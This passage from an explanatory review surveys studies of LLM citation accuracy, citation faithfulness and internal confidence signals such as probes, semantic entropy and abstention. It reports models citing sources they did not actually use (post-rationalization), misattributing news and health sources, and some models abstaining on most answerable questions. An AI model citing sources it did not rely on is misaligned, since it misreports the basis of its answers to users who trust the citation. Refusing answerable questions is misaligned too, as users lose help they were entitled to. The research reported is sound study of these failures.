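Smaller studies show that results depend heavily on the product and the question. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations* tested both chatbots with 11 questions about knee injuries. ChatGPT cited no studies, while Gemini cited 25 articles, 23 of which supported its claims. In one of the two failures, Gemini cited a paper's hypothesis as if it were a finding. None of the 25 articles appeared in the professional guidelines that the researchers used as their standard, so even Gemini's well-supported claims relied on different evidence than the guidelines did.

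Sources can also be too weak to show that an answer is right. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 540 answers from Microsoft's Copilot about dietary supplements and disease. The answers contained 3,081 links, nearly six each, but 72.7% of the links went to sources the researchers classed as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated health sites.

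Restricting a system to good sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that a study in *Nature Medicine* found that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed two tools that draw only on clinical sources. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the tools, disputes the study's methods.

### News answers

Two studies from 2025 examined news citations in different ways. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether chatbots could identify a source at all, as described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight search tools, making 1,600 queries. They asked for the headline, publisher, date and link, and chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results.

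The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Across the 200 queries put to Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly, but only 15 of its 200 answers were hedged. The researchers ran each query once, and people rarely paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. But the task tests citation in isolation, because the citation is the whole answer.

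The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied answers to ordinary news questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU (2025) reported serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. So at least 11% of the answers had serious sourcing problems but no major accuracy problem.

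The average combines very different results for different products. ASIS, an association for security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants.

### Did the model use the source it cited?

The audits compare answers with sources, so they can't detect the failure in the library's second claim, where the cited source was correct but the model had used another. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also helped to cause it. A model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a passage that supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and the result looks the same as an answer taken from the passage.

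The researchers tested for this with Command R+, a model that Cohere designed for RAG. The model first answered questions from five passages, with citations. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added phrase gives no evidence for the answer, so a model that cites the altered passage for the same statement is probably matching words.

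When the altered passage came from a random document, the model cited it in 12% of the cases where the original statement reappeared. The figure was 57% when the passage was one the model had judged relevant but not cited. The 57% figure measures how often planted words led the model to cite a passage. It doesn't show that up to 57% of citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful, as is often assumed.

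Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and stricter rules. They required exactly one citation per sentence and measured how often the model cited the same passage when it didn't contain the planted words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

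Planting words in a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on questions answered from web pages. These figures may be so far below 57% partly because Qwen was limited to one citation per sentence and had to drop the original passage to cite the altered one, whereas Command R+ could cite both.

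In one version of the test, the researchers planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. In the control runs, without the planted words, it cited the passage every time, so the high rate does not show that the planted words caused the citations.

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points. The agents worked from fixed passages instead of running their own searches, so the result may not carry over to normal use. But it gives no sign that training a model to answer correctly also teaches it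 to cite what it used.

The citations may also have moved because the model was following its instructions clumsily. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the changed cartoon summary does contain words from the answer. Even when a citation stays in place, the model may have answered from memory and added it afterward.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a sentence that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and recorded whether this made it more or less likely to begin a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question, as "Uganda" does in a question about its capital and in the sentence "Kampala is the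 capital of Uganda."

When researchers increased the strength of the parts of the model that promote citation by 20%, more than 90% of the missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on the answers. This suggests that the process that produces citations is partly separate from the one that produces answers. However, the model was small and each document was a single sentence built from a template, so larger systems with longer documents may behave differently.

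In systems with several agents, some of this process is visible in the logs. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors in deep-research reports back to the agent that introduced them. In one case, an agent cited a World Bank document for figures on central banks' investments, and the agent that wrote the final report kept the information but cited a different document. In another case, the report-writing agent paraphrased a note about a 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders and dropped the citation.

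### What a reader can do with a citation

The strongest case for citations is that they let a reader check an answer, which is useful even if citations don't predict correctness. A reader can open a link, but has nothing to compare with "82% confident" or any other signal read from inside a model. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors described using links to check answers, and one preferred Perplexity because it lists its sources.

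For checking whether an answer is right, it may not matter whether the model used the source it cites. If a reliable document supports the claim, the reader has good reason to believe it, even if the model wrote the claim from memory and found the document afterwards. Wallat and colleagues reply that legal and medical documents can be too complex for a simple comparison with the claim. A reader who can't fully judge the document relies on the model to have read it properly, and a citation added afterwards gives false assurance that it did.

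Checking also takes time. The trained raters in Liu and colleagues' study needed about four minutes for each answer with citations, including time to rate its fluency and helpfulness. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and each proposition needed its own check. If readers skip the check, a citation can do harm. The Tow Center's researchers quote a BBC report that found people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a trusted news brand, even when the answer is wrong.

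Better design can reduce the work of checking citations. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each important claim to specific evidence and show where sources contradict one another. ALCE cites passages of 100 words instead of whole web pages, partly because people can verify them more easily.

A short passage can also leave out what a reader most needs. In the library example, the date at the top of the 2019 notice would show a reader that the £2 charge might be out of date, but they would see the date only if the link opened the whole notice.

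## What do a model's internal signals add?

Retrieval scores, similarity checks and citations all come from comparing texts. A system can also use signals from the model that writes the answer. Researchers read the probabilities the model assigns to its words, compare several of its answers to the same question, prompt it for a confidence rating, or examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Examining activations requires full access to the model, while the other methods can often work through a commercial service.

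### The probability of an answer

Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler measure of confidence than the perplexity used in the earlier tests. If the model replies with only an option's number, its confidence is the probability it assigned to that number.

The model first computes a raw score for each option, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The results are often overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit z by a constant τ before the conversion:

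probability of option i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / sum of exp(zⱼ/τ) over all options j

With logits of 6, 2, 1 and 0, the first option has a probability of 0.97 if τ is 1, and 0.53 if τ is 4. Researchers choose τ on a separate set of questions, so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that a τ of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

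Probabilities are also harder to interpret for longer answers, because a model can word the same answer in several ways. It might write "£5", "five pounds" or "It costs £5", and the probability is split between these versions. Each version can then have a low probability even if the model would give the same amount every time.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about the meaning of an answer instead of its wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the calculation in three steps:

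1. Have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. An entailment model puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the probability p of each group is its share of the answers:

semantic entropy = −sum of p × log p over all groups

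Suppose a model answers the question about the library card ten times. Six answers mean £5, three mean £2 and one means £10. The entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1), or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differed.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that estimating semantic entropy takes a lot of compute, since every question needs many answers, and proposes a statistical method that needs less. *Semantic Entropy Probes* instead trains a classifier to predict the entropy from the model's activations.

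The method targets confabulations, where the model makes something up and could easily have made up something else. It can't catch an error that the model repeats. If the model learned the 2019 charge in training and answers £2 all ten times, the semantic entropy is 0.

### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model can judge its own answers. The model first answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

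With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding worked examples improved its calibration. On questions with short answers, showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. For a question about the third US president, the five might be James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, with Monroe as the answer to judge. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right far more often on answers it gave a P(True) above 0.5 than on its answers overall.

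Stated confidence is simpler still. The prompt asks for a percentage or a phrase such as "highly likely", and the system uses the reply without adjusting it. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) asked six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. All six were systematically overconfident. When the models rated answers they had already given, the AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.78 on trivia questions and from 0.50 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

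### Predicting success from the question alone

All of these signals except some forms of stated confidence are available only after the model has answered. A system that has to choose between answering and searching would benefit from an earlier signal.

Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer (IK stands for "I know"). They had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "know" and 10 with the label "don't know". An added output layer learned to predict the label from the model's internal state at the last token of the question. On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated.

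P(IK) transferred unevenly to other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and 0.606 on a passage-completion task. Calibration was often poor on new tasks. The training also adjusted the whole model, so P(IK), like the internal predictor of retrieval gain, is not simply a reading of information already in the model.

P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, changed when the prompt included a document, even though its training questions came without documents. The largest model's P(IK) was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

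A probe leaves the model unchanged. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of each question, let it answer, and sorted the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong. The probe is the line from the average activations of the wrong group to those of the right group:

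w = average(right) − average(wrong)

score = (h − midpoint) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the list of activations for a new question, and the midpoint lies halfway between the two averages. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones, w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new question with activations (3.5, 4.5) scores (1×3 + 1.5×4)/5, or 1.8, which is positive, so it falls on the side of the right answers.

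The researchers trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on six sets of questions. They compared it with stated confidence and with a classifier that read only an OpenAI embedding of the question. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models:

| Test questions | Question embedding | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
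| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The probe did well on kinds of factual questions it had not seen in training, but its predictions on GSM8K were useless, which suggests that it doesn't track the ability to reason through a problem. On trivia, however, the question embedding beat the probe for the other five models. The embedding contains no information about the answering model, so a probe's high AUROC doesn't by itself show that the probe has found information private to the model.

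Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions even though the prompt demanded an answer. These questions had the lowest probe scores, lower than questions the models answered incorrectly. On some questions with high scores, the models' answers were wrong but close. For example, Mistral 7B, one of the smaller models, had a high score for the birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich and was off by one year.

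### From the first word of the answer

Liu and colleagues read the activations slightly later, at the first token of the answer. A classifier trained on them predicted whether trivia answers were right with an average accuracy of 74% across the six models, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. For one model, Llama 3 8B, asking for its confidence in its answer worked better than reading its activations (79% against 76%).

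A technique called the logit lens usually gave a higher AUROC. It converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. On the trivia questions, a classifier using these probabilities had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the activations themselves. The classifier's most informative features measured uncertainty at the final layer, which is closely related to ordinary answer probability. The earlier layers together still predicted correctness better than the final layer alone, although they supplied many more features.

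Liu and colleagues then tested whether internal signals could distinguish a good document from a bad one. They gave four of the models a document with the right answer and a copy in which a language model had replaced that answer with a false one. Their signal combined two measurements from *ReDeEP*, described earlier. It rose when the model's answer drew on the document and fell when it drew on stored knowledge. On average, the signal was higher for the true document in 79% of cases.

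Stated confidence was higher for the true document in only about 20% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was probably this low because ties counted as failures, and a model that answers "90" for both documents produces a tie. The test also compared two versions of the same document. A working system usually has only one version, so it would need a threshold to judge it.

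### Retrieval score and confidence in the same test

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared a retrieval score directly with a model's confidence to find out what determines when a model abstains. They used multiple-choice versions of questions from SimpleQA, the factual test used in the audit of Google's AI Overviews. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options were Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

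GPT-4o first answered 1,000 questions with no option to abstain and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of each chosen option, calibrated with temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right.

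To compute the retrieval score, the researchers searched Wikipedia for each question and took the first 500 characters of the summaries of up to three articles. The score was the highest cosine similarity between the question and any of these texts. Retrieval failed for 320 questions, which received a score of 0.

The researchers then fitted a formula that converts each signal into a probability of abstaining. For a calibrated confidence of c, the formula was:

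P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(4.87c − 2.75))

At a confidence of 0.4, this gives a 69% chance of abstaining, and at 0.9 it gives 16%. To measure how well each formula fits, the researchers used pseudo-R², which compares it with a formula that gives every question the overall abstention rate:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the signal / log-likelihood without it)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a formula gave to GPT-4o's actual decisions. A pseudo-R² of 0 means the signal did not help predict those decisions, and 1 means it predicted every one with certainty.

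| Signal used alone | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | 0.106 |
| Question difficulty | 0.019 |
| Embedding of the question | 0.017 |
| Retrieval score | 0.005 |

The retrieval score explained almost nothing about when GPT-4o abstained, and adding it to a formula that already included confidence made no significant difference. The score also had a correlation of only 0.034 with question difficulty, measured by GPT-4o's average accuracy on each question over 20 runs with the options in different orders. A correlation that small is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 1,000. So whether Wikipedia had a closely matching summary did not predict whether GPT-4o could answer the question from memory.

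Kumaran and colleagues tested only whether the retrieval score can substitute for the model's confidence in what it remembers. GPT-4o never saw the retrieved text, so they couldn't measure whether the score predicts when the text would help. In the earlier tests where a model did read the passages, the top score weakly predicted answer quality, so retrieval scores may still be useful in a RAG system.

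The retriever was also simple. It used a small embedding model and only the openings of articles, while SimpleQA asks about details that often appear much further down. Failed searches got a score of 0, which ranked them above successful searches with negative cosines (the lowest was −0.165). A better search might have produced a more informative score. Confidence also had an advantage because it came from the same four options that the model later chose from, which were not given to the retriever.

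Confidence explained only a modest share of abstention. A formula that used only the overall abstention rate gave GPT-4o's actual decisions a geometric mean probability of 0.504. The mean was 0.506 with the retrieval score and 0.542 with confidence. Much of what determined whether GPT-4o abstained on a particular question lay outside these measures.

In another version of the test, the prompt told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. The threshold alone predicted abstention with a pseudo-R² of 0.105. Adding the retrieval score raised this to 0.113, while adding confidence raised it to 0.241. GPT-4o followed the instruction only loosely. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

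### Changing confidence from the inside

These results show that low confidence and abstention go together, but both could have some other cause. To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with a method called activation steering:

1. From questions that Gemma had answered correctly, they selected 25 where the best option was much more probable than abstaining and 25 where the two were close.
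2. They averaged Gemma's activations over each group and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from low confidence to high.
3. While Gemma processed 500 other questions, they added this direction to its activations at one layer, or subtracted it, at several strengths.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

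The direction clearly controls whether Gemma abstains, but it is less clear that it represents confidence in the ordinary sense. The researchers built it from the gap between the best option and option 5, the option to abstain, so it may partly represent a tendency to choose option 5. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real ones. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so this shift is close to a description of the change in behavior rather than a separate explanation for it.

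Steering also did little to help Gemma choose which questions to answer. When it answered only a third of them, 59.2% of its answers were right, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%.

### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues also collected stated confidence. After the first round, they showed each model its own answer and had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The table compares stated confidence with calibrated confidence for all four models in the study. The last three columns give the pseudo-R² for abstention, using formulas that also include difficulty, the retrieval score and the question embedding.

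| Model | AUROC for right answers: stated | AUROC for right answers: calibrated | Abstention: stated | Abstention: calibrated | Abstention: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.175 | 0.143 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.155 |

(The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's calibrated confidence, apparently on the separate questions used to choose τ, and doesn't explain the gap.)

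Stated confidence was consistently worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for Gemma it was barely better than chance. Yet it predicted abstention about as well, and using both measures worked better than using either alone. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure reflects part of a richer internal state. As evidence, they found that Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted both measures fairly well, and that adding one measure to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other.

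Alternatively, some feature of the questions may make a model cautious in both settings. The formulas controlled for the question embedding, but only through ten summary numbers that captured 23% of its variation. In either case, a model's decision to abstain depends partly on a signal that identifies its errors poorly, so an "I don't know" is weaker evidence of ignorance than it appears.

The models also abstained at very different rates, from 27% of questions for Gemma to 82% for DeepSeek. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4%.

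### What activations add to cheaper signals

Reading activations takes more engineering than reading answer probabilities, and many commercial models don't allow it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much activations add to all the signals that are easier to get. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their baseline combined the wording of the question and answer, token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and other signals available without activations. They then added an activation probe and recorded the change in AUROC.

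On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the probe raised the AUROC by 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for the other. The larger gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response. When the models had to recall the official codes of security weaknesses and attack techniques, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004.

The probe alone did better on the second task than on the first. It added so little there because the baseline was already nearly perfect. An error on that task meant a code that didn't exist, and for one model the code alone was enough for an AUROC of 0.98. A probe's standalone AUROC can therefore greatly overstate what it would add to a working system.

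*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a probe had a similarly small advantage over features of the prompt. It improved the accuracy of predicting correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points, and was 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects. These differences were within the noise of the experiment. The paper suggests that activations might be more informative about refusals than about errors because the model itself produces a refusal, so something in its activations must cause it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model may not represent.

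Gemma's activations in the steering study fit this explanation. A probe on them predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. The same activations predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, even after the researchers controlled for both measures of confidence.

Some tests show larger gains, though against weaker baselines. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on invented biographies, so there was a record of which facts it had seen. Classifiers then labelled its responses as reliable, questionable or having no basis in the training data. The classifiers that used the model's activations had an average F1 of about 74% across the three categories, compared with 53% for one that used only text features. They were less accurate (67% to 69%) at predicting whether the model had seen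 the requested facts. But a model may not recall a fact it has seen, and a system that has to decide whether to answer mostly needs to predict recall.

Activations may be most useful for comparing answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations could predict a correct solution early in a model's reasoning, before it stated an answer. Across different questions, they added little to a baseline that included the question's difficulty. But when the model answered the same question once correctly and once incorrectly, they could help tell the two attempts apart. Neither difficulty nor a retrieval score could do that, because each would be the same for both attempts.

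## Do internal signals amount to self-knowledge?

A probe that can tell a correct attempt at a question from an incorrect one may be using information that is also available in the model's written output. The probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used a small model's internal states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic questions. In 73 pairs of attempts, it ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens as ordinary text did about as well, which means that much of the information was available in the text.

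Sceptics suspect that probes usually detect something other than self-knowledge. A probe may respond to how hard a question looks, which any observer can see, or to whether the model has recalled something, even if what it recalled is wrong.

### What a probe may be reading

The words of a question help a lot in predicting whether a model will answer it correctly. Ashuach and colleagues reduced questions to their names and nouns and found that these accounted for a substantial part of a probe's success on factual questions. This fits the earlier result on trivia, where a classifier that used only an embedding of the question beat the probe for five of six models.

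A probe may also duplicate information already in the model's output probabilities. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict a model's error in guessing the next token of Wikipedia text. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the probe's score correlated at 0.514 with the model's actual error. The correlation fell to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top guess and the overall size of its activations. Across 14 models, the same controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation.

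Guessing the next token is a different task from answering a question correctly, so the 60% may not apply to the probes described earlier. Output confidence also comes from the model, so someone who sees only the question doesn't have it. Carmichael's result suggests that activations hold less extra information than a probe's raw score implies, but for these reasons it doesn't rule out self-knowledge.

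The amount of signal left over also varied between models. The Llama model with 1 billion parameters kept a clear signal, while the 3 and 8 billion parameter models had almost none. In a controlled comparison of two Pythia models, both developed the signal early in training, but one then lost it while it kept getting better at predicting text. A simple probe may therefore detect less about the errors of a more capable model.

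Probes can also perform better in tests than in use, because researchers often train and test them on artificial true and false statements. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built more realistic tests for two open models. Their results only partly confirmed earlier findings, and the probes still did not work well on text the models had generated themselves.

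### Predicting another model's success

If a model has private information about its own success, it should predict that success better than another model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They then trained each model to predict its own success and, separately, the other model's, using about 10,000 graded examples each time. The predictor received only the question in one version, and both the question and the answer in the other. The table gives the AUROCs on about 3,500 new questions.

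| Predictor | Qwen's success, from the question | Llama's success, from the question | Qwen's success, with its answer | Llama's success, with its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen was a better predictor than Llama in every column, including those for Llama's own success. When the answers were visible, Qwen's lead was larger on Llama's answers (0.087) than on its own (0.054). Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the material, which lets it detect more wrong answers from either model.

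The question-only columns are a fairer test, because knowing the right answer helps less when there is no answer to check. Qwen's lead was 0.031 for its own success and 0.006 for Llama's. The difference could reflect a little private information, but it is small enough to be noise.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead of AUROC. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would be about as accurate. The AUROCs are more informative because that predictor would score only 0.5.

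The researchers also tested five smaller models without any training, having each one judge its own success and that of the other four. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models judged themselves and 0.694 when they judged others. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, but it did worse at judging itself than at judging any of the others.

Records of other models' successes and failures were more useful than self-judgment for predicting success. Qwen3-8B predicted its own success with an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record, and 0.867 after training on the records of eight models, including itself. The improvement may be due to having about eight times as many examples. Adding the other seven models' records did not make the predictions worse, as it might have if each model's success depended mainly on something private to that model. The predictor trained on all eight models also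 reached 0.849 on Llama3-70B's answers, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own untrained judgment.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that estimating confidence is mostly a skill that a model can learn from records of past performance. Their predictors became more accurate by using the question, the chosen answer and the way the model phrased it, all of which an outside observer can see.

### Errors built on familiar associations

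Even a private signal might not indicate whether an answer is correct. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from its training. In their example, a model correctly completes "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". It may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although the answer is Honolulu. The name and the city often appear together in the training data, and this association can produce both the correct answer and the wrong one.

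Other errors have no such basis. A model that knows nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston may still say that she was born in Portland. To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues used a three-step procedure:

1. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences based on facts from Wikidata, a public database.
2. They prevented each model from drawing on the subject's name when it produced the answer, and measured how much its probabilities for the next token changed.
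3. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The researchers then tested how well various signals separated correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
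|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five signals detected unassociated errors well, but so did the subject's Wikipedia page views, which an outside observer could look up without running the model. For associated errors, page views and answer probability did no better than guessing, and the best probe was only moderately useful.

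The sorting procedure makes some of this contrast inevitable. An error counted as associated only if it depended on the subject's name more than the average correct answer did, so the researchers selected errors that resemble correct answers in at least one respect. They acknowledge this, but they also found the resemblance when they altered parts of the activations that they hadn't used for sorting. The best probe's 0.69 is also clearly above chance, so the activations contain some information about associated errors that isn't reflected in answer probability.

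Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but they were more common on well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most page views, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were the hard-to-detect kind. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often than obscure ones, so the share in ordinary use is probably higher than 16%.

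Research on how models recognise names points to a similar limit. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that researchers have identified circuits, or groups of connected components, that help a model distinguish known entities from unknown ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) is part of this work. Such a circuit could help a model avoid making up a birthplace for Brenda Johnston. But a model could recognise Obama's name without knowing where he was born, and the recognition signal could be equally strong for the question about his studies.

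An internal signal can therefore fail much as a retrieval score can. The library's 2019 notice scored 0.96 despite giving an outdated charge. A strong association between "Obama" and "Chicago" can produce high confidence whether or not Chicago is the right answer to this question. If the retrieved text repeats a familiar mistake, the retrieval score and the model's confidence could both be high for a wrong answer.

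### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons like Xiao and colleagues' can miss private information because language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

An invented example shows why this matters. Models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly:

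| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 500 | 100 |
| **A wrong** | 100 | 300 |

Suppose a probe on B's activations perfectly detects whether B will be right and nothing else. Used as a predictor of A's success, it would be correct on 800 of the 1,000 questions and have an AUROC of 0.79. If a probe on A's own activations also scored 0.79, both probes could still be detecting private information, each about its own model, so the equal scores would not show that A has none.

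On the 200 questions where the models disagree, B's signal is always wrong about A, so a probe on B's activations can't do well by predicting whether B succeeds.

Ashuach and colleagues applied this idea to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activations at the end of the question, and the others used the activations of the other two models and of an embedding model as these processed the same question.

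On the full sets of questions, Llama's and Qwen's own activations had no clear advantage over the other language models' activations in predicting each model's success. Gemma's own activations did slightly better on factual questions, but they were usually also the best for predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions in more useful detail.

The researchers then looked only at the questions on which the models disagreed. They kept the probes trained on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to detect the other model's success and predict the opposite. On factual questions, each model's own activations now had a statistically significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

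The paper gives the size of this advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that a model's own activations close:

share closed = (AUROC from own activations − best AUROC from others) / (1 − best AUROC from others)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the best outside source had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own activations had about 0.53, an increase of 0.034 that closes 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. When the researchers included a larger model, Qwen3-32B, among the outside sources, the increase ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 across the nine combinations and was no longer significant in two of them.

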